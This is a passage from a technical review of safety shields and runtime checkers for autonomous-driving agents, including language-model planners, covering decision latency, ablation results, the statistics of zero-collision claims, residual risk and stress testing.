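2. The language model writes that the truck is slow and the left lane is free ahead, and answers "change left".
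3. The parser extracts "change left" and passes it to the checker.
4. The checker calculates that the car behind needs a gap of 120 m under the cautious RSS values, and rejects the maneuver.
5. The system executes a substitute, tries the model's second choice, or tells the model why the maneuver failed and asks again.

Asking the agent again after a rejected action makes sense only with a language model, since a Q-network would return the same values. Suppose the model receives the message "gap behind 60 m, required 120 m" and answers "slower", which passes the check. If each reply takes 2 seconds, the car behind is 40 m away by then, and the gap to the truck has shrunk to 88 m.

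Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, built this kind of feedback into a highway-env system. GPT-4 only picks a target lane. A trajectory planner then searches for control commands that keep the car in that lane and away from all predicted positions of other cars. If no solution exists, the system reports this to GPT-4 and asks for another lane. If that fails too, a fallback controller stays in the lane and brakes for the car ahead, but it ignores the car behind.

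### What changes when text replaces Q-values

The safety test needs only the traffic state and the proposed maneuver, so the tests from the earlier sections also work here. The language model can be a black box, as in a Simplex system.

A language model's proposal may be unusable because free text can contain no maneuver, several maneuvers or one that is unavailable. The parser has to treat such an answer as no proposal and leave control to the fallback controller. The system in *Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026), for example, discards any answer that does not fit a fixed template.

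A deep Q-network gives every maneuver a value, so a shield that rejects the best one can take the next best, but a language model usually outputs just one. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) therefore prompts GPT-4o for three combinations of speed and lane choice, ranked from best to worst, and executes the first that passes the check. Alshiekh and colleagues had proposed the same kind of list for reinforcement learning. In tests on 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the three combinations passed 99.8 percent of the time. The list doesn't show how much worse the second choice is than the first.

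*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) uses a model called Jev, which reads text and returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing an answer. The probabilities rank all the permitted answers, and there is no generated text to parse.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. When Qu and colleagues repeated questions about passengers' commands three times, GPT-6-luna's answers changed in 8.7 percent of cases and GPT-4o-mini's in 0.7 percent, while Jev's never changed. GPT-4o-mini's answers varied even with its randomness setting at zero. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes such variation to small rounding differences in the hardware, which can change one word and then everything after it.

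A language model may propose different maneuvers for the same scene. This variation doesn't weaken a sound check, because the check tests every maneuver the model proposes. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes the similar point that not every model call in a controlled process has to be repeatable. But the same scene may lead to a veto in one run and not in the next, so an evaluation needs several runs per scene.

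A checker should test the maneuver and ignore the agent's written reasoning, which may have little to do with the maneuver. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared vision-language driving models trained with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning barely changed the planning scores, while leaving out information about the car's own motion and route lowered them considerably. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that this does not show whether a trained model's trajectory would change if its reasoning did, and proposes editing the reasoning to test this. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that a planner can produce a safe trajectory with a misleading explanation, so a mismatch between the two can be harmless.

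### Sixty metres per reply

A car moving at 30 m/s travels 60 m while a language model takes 2 seconds to reply. The checker therefore has to test the maneuver against the traffic present when it would begin, not the traffic described in the prompt.

A checker that uses the state from when the prompt was written can approve a lane change that no longer passes by the time the model answers. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it in the left lane are both driving at 30 m/s, 110 m apart. The cautious RSS distance is 103 m, so "change left" would pass when the system writes the prompt. While the model is answering, the driver behind accelerates at 2 m/s². Two seconds later, the gap is still 106 m, but that car is now at 34 m/s and the required distance has grown to 141 m.

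The table shows how far a car travels at 30 m/s during one decision. For comparison, it includes SimLingo, a vision-language model built for driving, whose average response time comes from *ROSE-Drive* (2026). The value for Steins;Gate Drive is calculated from the delays reported in its paper.

| System | Time per decision | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with predictions (Qu and colleagues) | 0.25 s | 7.5 m |
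| SimLingo (*ROSE-Drive*) | 0.54 s | 16 m |
| Qwen3 on a local computer (Lin and colleagues) | 0.67 s | 20 m |
| GPT-6-luna with predictions (Qu and colleagues) | 2.2 s | 66 m |
| GPT-5.4 mini (Qiu and Schotten) | about 4 s | 120 m |
| GPT-4o (Lin and colleagues) | 5.56 s | 167 m |
| DiLu (Wen and colleagues) | 5–10 s | 150–300 m |

SanDRA's safety check took only 0.033 seconds, in which the car travels 1 m, so repeating it just before execution costs almost nothing.

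The car also needs a safe way to drive while it waits for the language model. SanDRA's strictest check covers only the next 1.6 seconds. If a new answer arrived every 5.56 seconds, the car would spend about 4 seconds of each cycle on its fail-safe trajectory, unless the checker kept extending the last maneuver. The experiments could not reveal this problem. Each run covered 6 seconds of traffic with a decision every 0.2 seconds, so the simulation must have paused while GPT-4o answered.

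*SWIFT* (2026) tested a driving system in CARLA with added delays while traffic kept moving, using 220 routes per random seed. The system's driving score fell from 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 seconds to 50.2 with 0.5 seconds and 11.3 with 1 second. Longer delays also meant fewer decisions, so the drop in score reflects both effects.

Qiu and Schotten deal with the delay by planning ahead. GPT-5.4 mini chooses a maneuver for the next few seconds and specifies conditions for keeping it, such as a gap ahead of at least 12 m, and for canceling it, such as a time-to-collision below 2 seconds. Code checks these conditions against the current traffic at every step and switches to a fallback action if the plan is no longer valid. With 4-second plans, the model had about enough time to prepare the next plan before the last one expired.

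Qiu and Schotten ran ten highway simulations of 20 steps for each of five plan lengths. Longer plans slowed the car, from an average of 73 km/h with 1-second plans to 69 km/h with 4-second plans and 50 km/h with 12-second plans. They credit the runtime check with the system's safety, but these runs cannot confirm that because no car collided at any plan length. The language model also fills in the thresholds itself. At 20 m/s, about the average speed with the shortest plans, the cautious RSS rule would require 56.5 m, not 12 m.

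Each time a checker vetoes a language model's decision and queries the model again, the system must wait for another reply. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) reports this problem in tests where general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a cone course at up to 3.5 m/s. In one development run, the car moved 2.4 m while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the planned path. Because every rejection required another full model reply, the final version limits steering commands to what the car can do instead of rejecting them. *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar inefficiency when a fast trajectory planner rejects plans from a slower language model.

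Limiting commands doesn't work for maneuvers such as "change left", but a designer could check every maneuver before prompting the model. The prompt could then list only the maneuvers that pass, like an action mask, and the checker would test the chosen one again before execution. In SanDRA, checking all 12 combinations took less time than one GPT-4o reply.

### Checker, prompt or memory?

Wang and colleagues tested their system on lane changes with and without some of its parts. They used DriveLikeAHuman, an earlier language-model agent, as the baseline.

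| System | Collisions | Successful lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLikeAHuman | 47.1% | 41.2% |
| Complete system | 0% | 100% |
| Without the fallback controller | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| Without feedback on rule violations | 0% | 92.3% |

The fallback controller prevented the collisions, while feedback mainly helped the car complete its lane changes. The evidence is limited, however. Wang and colleagues report 17 episodes, but the percentages in the last two rows fit 13, with three collisions in one row and one failed lane change in the other.

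Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu in highway-env, using GPT-4o. One version of SanDRA's check assumes that other cars keep their speed, and another uses set-based prediction. Each cell of the next table covers 30 runs and gives the share of runs without a collision, followed by the average distance driven in those runs.

| System | Four lanes | Four lanes, denser | Five lanes, denser |
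|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% / 117 m | 53.3% / 95 m | 76.7% / 102 m |
| SanDRA, constant speed | 83.3% / 114 m | 73.3% / 94 m | 83.3% / 99 m |
| SanDRA, set-based | 100% / 114 m | 100% / 89 m | 100% / 86 m |
| SanDRA, set-based with traffic rules | 100% / 86 m | 100% / 70 m | 100% / 72 m |

The two versions of SanDRA without traffic rules use the same model and prompt, so the difference in their results comes from the check. SanDRA uses no memory of past cases. With the weaker check, it did worse than the unchecked DiLu in the lightest traffic, so adding a checker doesn't guarantee an improvement.

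Adding traffic rules to the set-based check reduced the distance by 16 to 25 percent. The car often started too close to the vehicle ahead and had to brake first, and the fail-safe action was active about a quarter of the time. In a separate test, putting the rules into the prompt made the model's first choice only slightly safer. The study did not test SanDRA's prompt without a check, or a driver that picks safe maneuvers at random, so it does not show how much the language model contributes.

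A prompt can make a language model cautious without making it drive well. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), models that were given time-to-collision values and told to put safety first often avoided collisions at least as well as reinforcement-learned policies, but they drove very slowly and almost never changed lanes, even with plenty of room.

Giving the model the results of a safety calculation helps more. In Qu and colleagues' system, a second, small language model, trained on simulated or recorded traffic, predicts how nearby cars would move over the next 2 seconds for each maneuver. Code converts these predictions into results such as "collision within 1.5 s" and adds them to Jev's prompt. A simpler variant replaces the trained model with the assumption that other cars keep their speed. Jev's instructions are to avoid dangerous maneuvers if a safe one exists, but nothing enforces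 this. In the comparison version, Jev received only an ordinary description of the scene.

| Test, with 500 results per version | Scene description only | Learned prediction | Constant-speed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated merging | 26.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Recorded US highway traffic | 48.2% | 2.8% | 1.8% |

The percentages are collision rates. In the second test, recorded cars followed their original paths until the ego vehicle got too close in front of them, then reacted to it.

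Even the simple prediction prevented most collisions, so Jev's main weakness was working out the consequences from positions and speeds. The learned prediction was more useful when a passenger asked the car to stop in the merging test. The simple one labeled slowing down as dangerous in 36 percent of decisions because it assumed that the car behind would not brake, while the learned one did so in 9 percent.

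A veto would have added little in the merging test. When a safe maneuver existed, Jev followed the safety instruction in 98.7 percent of decisions, and only one of the 12 remaining collisions came from a choice that broke it. Eight involved a car trapped near the end of the ramp, where every maneuver had looked dangerous for several steps. Preventing those would require a check that looks further ahead, or one that allows a maneuver only if it ends in an invariably safe state. A guarantee still requires a veto, because an instruction cannot rule out a dangerous choice.

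*Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) reports the most extreme comparison, varying the safety layer around 22 cars controlled by a language model in dense traffic. There were no collisions with the full layer, 84 with a softer version and 7,848 with a minimal one. All three results come from a single random seed. The full layer sets a car's speed to 0.5 m/s whenever the gap falls below 0.2 m, which real brakes could do only if the car had almost stopped already.

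These studies attribute most of their gains to explicit predictions and safety calculations, whether the system puts them in the prompt or uses them to veto actions. Memory clearly helped DiLu, but none of the studies tests memory and a checker both separately and together.

### When the checker depends on a language model

Some systems leave the safety check to a second language model. Lin and colleagues include DiLu in this group because it uses GPT-4 as a reviewer. A second model may catch mistakes, but there is no proof of when its judgment is correct, and it may make the same errors as the first.

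A rule-based check can also depend on a language model for its facts. In *SafeAuto* (2025), a network of weighted traffic rules checks maneuvers from a model that processes images and text. An object detector and GPT-4o supply the facts, so an error from either could make a correct rule approve a dangerous maneuver. The rules are also less strict than fixed limits because their weights allow exceptions.

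*GuardAD* (2026) adds logical rules to DriveLM, a vision-language driving model. In a CARLA scenario where a pedestrian suddenly runs into the road, it reports 13 collisions for DriveLM alone, 8 with the added rules and 7 for an experienced human driver, with 20 trials per condition. The researchers evaluated DriveLM offline, so it never controlled the car. They counted a collision if the system gave no stop command in the 2.5 seconds before the recorded crash, so a stop command just before impact would count as a success.

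Language models can help write rules before the drive, which code then enforces. *AgentSpec* (2025) provides a language for such rules and tests some that language models generated. Engineers can inspect these rules in advance. One of *AgentSpec*'s example rules for cars increases the following distance when a vehicle is within 10 m. An engineer could see that this is too late for a highway, since stopping from 30 m/s takes 56 m even when braking at 8 m/s².

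## Testing a zero-collision claim and estimating the remaining risk

A test without collisions puts an upper limit on the collision rate, but with few runs that limit is high. It also applies only to the traffic in the test and the collisions the researchers chose to count. A shield's safety proof likewise holds only while its assumptions are true.

### What zero collisions in n runs can show

If every run has the same probability $p$ of a collision and the runs are independent, the probability of no collision in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

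$$p_{95}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 runs without a collision, as in the left-turn tests by Bouton and colleagues, the 95 percent upper bound on the collision rate is 0.03 percent, or one collision in about 3,300 runs. If the true rate were 0.01 percent, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing no collisions in 10,000 runs.

Confirming a collision rate below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 runs without a collision. A shield whose true rate is exactly 0.01 percent would pass this test only 5 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a shield would need a true rate of about 0.00035 percent, nearly 30 times lower than the target. A team that expects its shield to be only slightly better than the target should therefore plan a longer test that allows for some collisions. The upper bound on the collision rate is about $4.7/n$ after one collision in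 $n$ runs and about $6.3/n$ after two.

The urban set-based shield of Krasowski and colleagues caused no collisions at three intersections in Aachen, but the test sets were small. They tested on 30 percent of the scenarios from each site, which gives these approximate test set sizes:

| Site | Test scenarios | Upper bound with the shield | Collisions without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 590 | 0.5% | 24 (4.1%) |
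| Frankenburg | 571 | 0.5% | 41 (7.2%) |
| Heckstraße | 288 | 1.0% | 4 (1.4%) |

Chance cannot explain the difference at the first two sites, but the evidence at Heckstraße is weak. If the shield had no effect, each of the four collisions there would be equally likely under either policy, and all four would occur under the unshielded policy 1 time in 16.

The training scenarios test the shield almost as well as new ones would, because a policy can adapt to the scenarios it trains on but this shield has no learned parts. The trained policies also caused no collisions in the training scenarios. All 4,829 scenarios together give an upper bound of about 0.06 percent on the collision rate averaged over the three sites.

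These bounds assume independent runs. Two scenarios from the same minute of recorded traffic can contain the same vehicles, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated ones. Repeating a scenario adds no evidence if the policy and the traffic behave identically each time. If a team changes the shield after a collision, the count of collision-free runs has to restart at zero, preferably with new scenarios.

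The strength of the evidence for a shield also depends on the number of vetoes. Suppose a careful policy completes 10,000 runs without a collision, and the shield has to prevent a dangerous maneuver in only 50 of them. Those 50 successes are compatible with a shield that fails up to 6 percent of the time when the car needs it.

Wang and Althoff avoided this problem by testing their highway shield with random actions. About 2,320 of these runs had a feasible start, and the ego vehicle caused no collision in any of them, which gives an upper bound of 0.13 percent on the rate of such collisions. Testing with random actions still doesn't replace testing with a trained policy, because a policy rewarded for using small gaps will learn to enter situations that random driving rarely reaches.

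### What the count leaves out

Krasowski and colleagues state several exclusions in their urban study. Whether each is fair depends on the claim the result has to support.

| Left out | When leaving it out is fair | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Starts that are not invariably safe | When testing the proof, which assumes a safe start | How the car copes after someone cuts in too closely |
| Vehicles that appear nearby within the first planning cycle | When they appear only because the recording starts or ends there | Vehicles that come out from behind an obstacle |
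| Pedestrians and cyclists | When the claim covers only cars | Much of the danger in a city |
| Sensor errors and blocked views | When the claim covers only the decision | Errors in what the car detects |
| A complex junction where the shielded car mostly stopped | When the claim covers only the simpler sites | How often the shield makes a trip impossible |
| Collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause | When the other driver could have avoided them, or when the claim covers only fault | Harm to the people in the car |

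Unlike the other exclusions, the junction was left out because of how the shield behaved there. The goal-reaching rate averages 28 percent across the three remaining sites, and would average 21 percent across all four if the car had never reached its goal at the junction. The missing traffic signs and lights explain why the shield did so badly there, but readers still need that result to judge how it performs at ordinary intersections.

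The number of excluded scenarios matters as much as the reason for excluding them. Wang and Althoff removed 16.5 percent of their highway scenarios before training because the shield could not find a safe plan along the road even at the start. They kept another 1.1 percent, in which only the sideways plan failed, because a different speed might have made that plan possible. The urban study gives the rule for unsafe starts but not the number of scenarios removed.

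Removing one start in six limits how far the result applies to real traffic, although it does not weaken a test of the proof. In the recordings, a human driver got through each of the removed situations. If such situations are as common on the road, a real shielded car would often be in a state its proof does not cover.

### Who decides whose fault it was

The urban study excluded collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, such as being hit from behind, from its count and does not report how many there were. In Wang and Althoff's test with random actions, other vehicles hit the ego vehicle in 14 percent of the runs with a feasible start, but a table of only at-fault collisions would show 0 percent.

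A fault rule should be precise enough for a program to apply, and researchers should fix it before they see the results. RSS can serve as such a rule. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses it to measure the share of time steps in which the car's response breaks the RSS rules, and treats the car as at fault only if this share exceeds a chosen limit. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian walks into the front corner of a car that is already braking hard. The car's response is proper at every step, so the collision is not its fault.

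If the shield enforces the same rules that are used to assign fault, a count of zero at-fault collisions shows only that the software applies those rules correctly. A car that obeys RSS perfectly can never be at fault under RSS, even when it crashes. Set-based shields have the same problem when the car is never counted as at fault in a collision where another driver broke a rule that the shield's prediction assumed drivers would follow. Reporting all collisions alongside the at-fault ones solves this problem.

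### Recorded cars that cannot react

In log replay, the car behind never brakes for the ego vehicle, so it is fair to exclude collisions that a real driver would have avoided. But excluding all rear-end collisions also hides cases in which the shield's braking would have caused a real crash.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s and its fallback maneuver brakes at 8 m/s², so it stops after 14 m. A driver following at the same speed takes one second to react.

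- With a gap of 25 m, the driver has to brake at 4.7 m/s². A real driver could do this, so the replayed collision is an artifact.
- With a gap of 10 m, the driver has to brake at more than 12 m/s². Hardly any car can do this, so the collision would probably have happened on a real road.

In the second case, the driver was following too closely and would be at fault. The collision still results from the shield's decision to brake, and an evaluation should count it separately.

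In an intersection test, replay can also make the goal-reaching rate lower than it would be among real drivers. Suppose that in the recording, another driver let the removed car pass and then drove on at second 4. If the shield delays the ego vehicle until then, the recorded car drives on anyway, although its driver might have kept waiting. But replay can also make results look too good, because it leaves out some of the behavior that makes merging dangerous. For example, a recorded driver never speeds up to close a gap in response to the ego vehicle's signal.

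### A simulator that shares the shield's assumptions

Replay has an advantage over many simulators because the recorded drivers did not follow the shield's model. When simulated drivers do follow it, as in the 2019 left-turn study by Bouton and colleagues, a test can reveal programming errors and show whether a coarse grid does harm, but it cannot show whether the model is accurate.

For example, suppose a shield assumes that 5 percent of drivers fail to yield and calculates a collision risk of 0.001 for a crossing. If the simulated drivers also fail to yield 5 percent of the time, a long test will confirm the 0.001. If 20 percent of real drivers fail to yield, the true risk is 0.004, but the simulation will still give about 0.001, however many runs it includes.

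The remedy is to take the simulated drivers from a different source, such as recorded data or a second driver model, and then make them drive worse, much as Cano Córdoba did with CARLA's standard driver.

### A car that stays safe by waiting

A simulated car can avoid causing collisions by staying parked. The shielded car in Aachen reached its goal in only 25 to 30 percent of test scenarios, so part of its safety may come from not entering the intersection.

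At Heckstraße, the shielded car completed about 83 trips without a collision, which gives an upper bound of about 3.6 collisions per 100 completed trips. The unshielded car completed about 216 trips and had four collisions, or 1.9 per 100. Per completed trip, the Heckstraße data do not show that the shield helped.

Across all three sites, the shielded car completed about 400 trips with no collisions, which puts the upper bound on its collision rate at about 0.7 per 100 trips. The unshielded car had 69 collisions and about 860 completed trips, or 8 collisions per 100 completed trips. The shield's advantage is therefore real, but there is less evidence for it than 1,449 test scenarios would suggest.

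In Wang and Althoff's random test, 57 percent of the runs with a feasible start ran out of time, partly because the driving was random. A useful comparison is a car that always takes the fallback maneuver, since a policy is only worth having if it makes more progress than that car.

### From collisions per run to collisions per kilometre

A collision rate per run is hard to interpret without knowing how long a run lasts. In the highway study by Krasowski and colleagues, a scenario lasts about 12 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 333 m. Ten thousand such runs would be 33 hours or about 3,300 km of driving. If none had a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate would be one in 11 hours, or one in 1,100 km.

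The Aachen test sets are much smaller. If each scenario lasted 10 seconds, the 288 scenarios at Heckstraße would total 48 minutes, and zero collisions would rule out only collision rates above one every 16 minutes.

For comparison, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counts roughly six million police-reported crashes a year, and vehicles in the country drive about 5 trillion km, which works out to about one crash per 860,000 km. Because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, an individual vehicle is in a crash roughly every 500,000 km. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a shielded car does at least as well would take 1.5 million km without a collision, or about 4.5 million runs of 12 seconds.

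The comparison is rough for several reasons:

- Police reports leave out many minor crashes, while a simulator usually counts every contact.
- The human figure includes crashes that were someone else's fault, and many driving studies remove those.
- It covers rain, darkness, drunk drivers and old cars, which most simulations leave out.
- Test scenarios often concentrate on merges and intersections, where a kilometre is more dangerous than on an empty road.

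Some of these differences favor the simulated car and others count against it, so the ratio of the two figures does not measure how much safer the car is. The calculation does show that a few thousand short runs are far too few to support a claim about human-level safety.

A fairer comparison tests the policy and the human driver on the same scenes. In log replay, the goal is where the removed car ended up, so the human driver reached it every time by definition. Near misses, such as how often each driver gets closer than a safe distance, are more useful to compare because they are much more common than crashes.

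### Which driving studies have a guarantee

Tests of this size cannot establish a very low collision rate, so much of the case for a shield depends on its proof. Wang and Althoff list the guarantees available in each of 29 driving studies.

| Guarantee | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| For unlimited time, given physical limits and traffic rules | 4 |
| With a certain probability | 3 |
| Only for an accurate model or simplified vehicle dynamics | 2 |
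| Until the end of the planned trajectory | 4 |
| For one time step | 2 |
| None | 14 |

Six of the 14 studies without a guarantee rely on rewards or risk estimates, which can make a car safer but cannot rule out a collision. Others have a safety check that does not support a proof of safety. One keeps a constant gap, which is too short at some speeds. Another uses RSS but assumes that braking is always safe at an intersection, although a car that stops in the middle can block crossing traffic.

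Even the guarantees for a planned trajectory are narrower than they seem, because two of the four studies consider only stationary obstacles and a third assumes that one central policy controls all the vehicles.

At least three of the four studies with the strongest guarantee come from teams that included Althoff, so the researchers who made the classification were partly judging their own approach. But their reasons for each entry are specific enough to check.

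### What residual risk consists of

Residual risk is the probability of harm that remains with the shield running. It has two parts. A probabilistic shield accepts some risk by design, even when its model is correct. Any shield can also fail because one of its assumptions turns out to be false. If $r_{\text{design}}$ is the accepted risk and $A_1, A_2,\dots$ are the assumptions, then

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\le r_{\text{design}}+\sum_i \Pr(A_i\text{ fails})\,\Pr(\text{harm}\mid A_i\text{ fails}).$$

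The formula holds even if several assumptions tend to fail together, as when rain makes the road slippery and blocks a sensor's view. But each conditional probability then has to account for cases where other assumptions also fail.

Suppose a car makes one risky decision per crossing, and a probabilistic shield with $\lambda=0.9999$ checks it. The accepted risk is then at most 0.0001. Two assumptions can fail, with the following made-up probabilities:

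- The road is more slippery than assumed on 1 percent of crossings. The car then needs an emergency stop once in 1,000 crossings and collides in half of those cases. This adds 0.000005.
- A driver ignores the right of way on one crossing in 50,000, and a quarter of these cases end in a collision. This also adds 0.000005.

The total is 0.00011, or about one collision in 9,000 crossings, and most of it is the accepted risk. A set-based shield with the same two weaknesses has no accepted risk by design, so its total is 0.00001.

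Making the threshold stricter eventually helps less. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.99999 reduces the total from 0.00011 to 0.00002. Raising it again to 0.999999 only reduces the total to 0.000011, and the car may have to wait longer at every crossing. The accepted risk can add up over a trip with many decisions.

### Harder braking and slippery roads

The urban shield assumes that no vehicle can brake harder than 8 m/s². Suppose the ego vehicle and the car ahead both drive at 15 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and equal braking, the required gap is 4.5 m. If better tires let the car ahead brake at 10 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it after 1.3 seconds, with a speed difference of 5 m/s (18 km/h). Braking 25% harder than the assumed limit can therefore cause a crash at a distance that was verified as safe, though not a very severe one.

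Low friction is more dangerous when the ego vehicle has to stop before crossing traffic than when it follows another car. If the road allows only 5 m/s² of braking and both cars have similar tires, the car ahead can't stop as quickly either, so a following distance based on equal braking remains long enough. But to stop before crossing traffic from 15 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 22.5 m on this road, not the 14 m the shield calculated. If it plans to stop at the edge of a conflict zone, it enters the zone at about 33 km/h.

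Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested what happens when a shield's values are out of date. A simulated vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The shield kept the distance to each obstacle longer than the braking distance,

$$\frac{m v^2}{2F_b},$$

where $m$ is the vehicle's mass, $v$ its speed toward the obstacle and $F_b$ its maximum braking force. Stolz and colleagues trained policies for a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5. At a braking force of 0.5, the true braking distance is four times as long as the outdated shield assumes.

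With the outdated shield, the vehicle collided with obstacles, mostly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. After the shield was updated with the correct values, there were no collisions at any setting. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. When they were strong, it restricted the policy less, and the vehicle reached its goal more often. Retraining the policy as well made little difference at many settings.

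Each setting had 500 episodes, 100 for each of five policies, so zero collisions puts an upper bound of about 0.6 percent on the collision rate. The obstacles didn't move, and the updated shield received the exact new values from the simulator. The experiment shows that updating the shield works once the change is known, but on a road the car would first have to detect that its brakes had become weaker or the surface icier.

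The same paper explains why a designer cannot allow for every possible change in advance. A shield that assumes icy roads all year would be safe but would hardly let the car drive. Wide safety margins are therefore practical only for small uncertainties, and large changes require updating the shield.

### Drivers who break the rules

A set-based shield's proof does not apply when another driver runs a stop sign. When Wang and Althoff's shield cannot find a safe trajectory, for example because another driver has broken the law, the car first follows the last plan it verified. If that plan runs out, an emergency controller takes over. It brakes fully if the car is too close to the one ahead, and otherwise accelerates fully to get away from the one behind. Wang and Althoff chose this simple rule to make their results easy to reproduce, and do not present it as the best response.

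Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their urban shield. The planner behind its fallback maneuvers was optimized for comfort, which limits how quickly it can react. This matters most when another road user breaks a rule. They do not count such collisions against the shield, and they do not measure how many a faster reaction would have prevented.

A test could measure this by letting a fixed share of simulated drivers, such as 1, 5 or 20 percent, ignore the right of way and counting all collisions. The result would estimate the second factor in the residual-risk formula, the probability of harm once the assumption has failed. Traffic recordings could provide the first factor, how often real drivers ignore the right of way.

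Wang and Althoff's comparison of set-based prediction with a simpler method, described earlier, is a good model for such tests. They varied the length of the plans from 0.04 to 4 seconds, which shows the length at which the simpler method becomes dangerous. Their set-based prediction caused no crashes at any length.

### What the robust and adaptive shields of 2026 achieve

Traffic can also change gradually, for example when roadworks send more cars through a junction or local drivers yield less often than the model assumes. The shield's probabilities then become wrong. Robust shields guard against this by using a range for each probability, and adaptive shields keep updating their estimates.

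*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calculates its ranges from samples, using the same statistics as the $3/n$ rule. In its tests, a shield built from simple averages often missed the required level of safety with few or a moderate number of samples. The robust shield met that level at every sample size for which it existed, but with very few samples the ranges were too wide for any shield to meet the requirement.

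The ranges have to be wide because all of them must be correct at once. Suppose a small model has 1,000 transitions and the required overall confidence is 95 percent. Each range may then have only a 0.00005 probability of being wrong. If an event never occurs in $n$ samples, its upper bound is about $10.6/n$ instead of $3/n$. To show that drivers in one situation brake suddenly less than once in 10,000 times, the system would need about 106,000 observations of that situation.

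No amount of data can show that an event is impossible, so the paper assumes either that the designer knows which events can happen or that every possible event has some minimum probability. The second assumption is hard to defend in traffic, because a driver can do something that occurs once in a million encounters.

The tests covered video streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 15 evaluation episodes for each of three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 6.4 percent. The evidence for the guarantee is therefore the proof, which assumes that the samples come from the environment where the system is later used. It does not cover traffic that changes after data collection.

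In principle, an adaptive shield can respond to such changes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested such a shield in five small environments, none of which involved road traffic and all of which had fixed transition probabilities. In the one closest to driving, an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft. With the standard settings, 8.3 percent of the final policy's episodes in that environment were unsafe. The shield's limit was 5 percent, but like the per-decision thresholds discussed earlier, it does not apply to a whole episode.

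Three of the paper's findings are useful for testing any shield that relies on probabilities:

- How far the shield looks ahead can decide everything. In one environment, the learner chose between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead, 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe. At 100 steps or more, none were.
- More frequent updates did not make the aircraft safer. Updating every 250 episodes gave 12.9 percent unsafe episodes, compared with 7.0 percent for every 2,000.
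- Cautious estimates sometimes led to a less safe policy. The learner found a mediocre route early, and the shield then kept it there because it had too little data about better ones.

The learner also chose 5 percent of its actions at random without any shield, because it would otherwise have learned too little. Unshielded random actions are acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

The evidence from traffic is older and concerns traffic lights rather than driving decisions. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) updated shields as the flow of cars changed, and measured waiting times, not collisions.

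### Searching for rare failures

Random testing spends nearly all its time on harmless situations. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find dangerous ones. A second learner controls the car's environment, including pedestrian movements and sensor errors, and is rewarded for causing a failure.

In Corso and colleagues' version, the learner loses points at every step, and more for unlikely choices, such as a very large sensor error. If the run ends without a failure, it loses another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. The distance term shows whether the learner is getting closer to a collision. The best strategy is to cause a failure in the most likely way, which is what an engineer needs to know.

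In one experiment, a rule-based driver approached a crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians on the road, and coming within half a metre counted as a failure. The basic search found 25 failures. In all of them, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped, which no shield could prevent.

They then rewarded the search for finding failures that differed from earlier ones.

| Type of failure | Basic search | Search for different failures |
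|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Another experiment rewarded the search only if the car had broken the RSS rules. The search then found failures such as the car not stopping for a pedestrian because of sensor errors. In most of the failures it found, the car behaved improperly more than a quarter of the time.

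A similar search could test a shielded policy in two ways. The first keeps the environment within the shield's assumptions. A sound shield should never cause a collision there, so a single failure would mean the proof or the software contains an error. The second also varies friction, braking limits or delays beyond those assumptions, to find which assumption has to be violated least to cause a crash.

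A search does not measure how often failures happen, because it looks for them on purpose. The 10 failures caused by cars in the table do not mean that 40 percent of real failures would be of this kind. A method called importance sampling can give a rate. It makes rare events more common in the test and then gives each run a weight to correct for this:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{collision in run }i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

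Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of the events in run $i$ in real traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the test.

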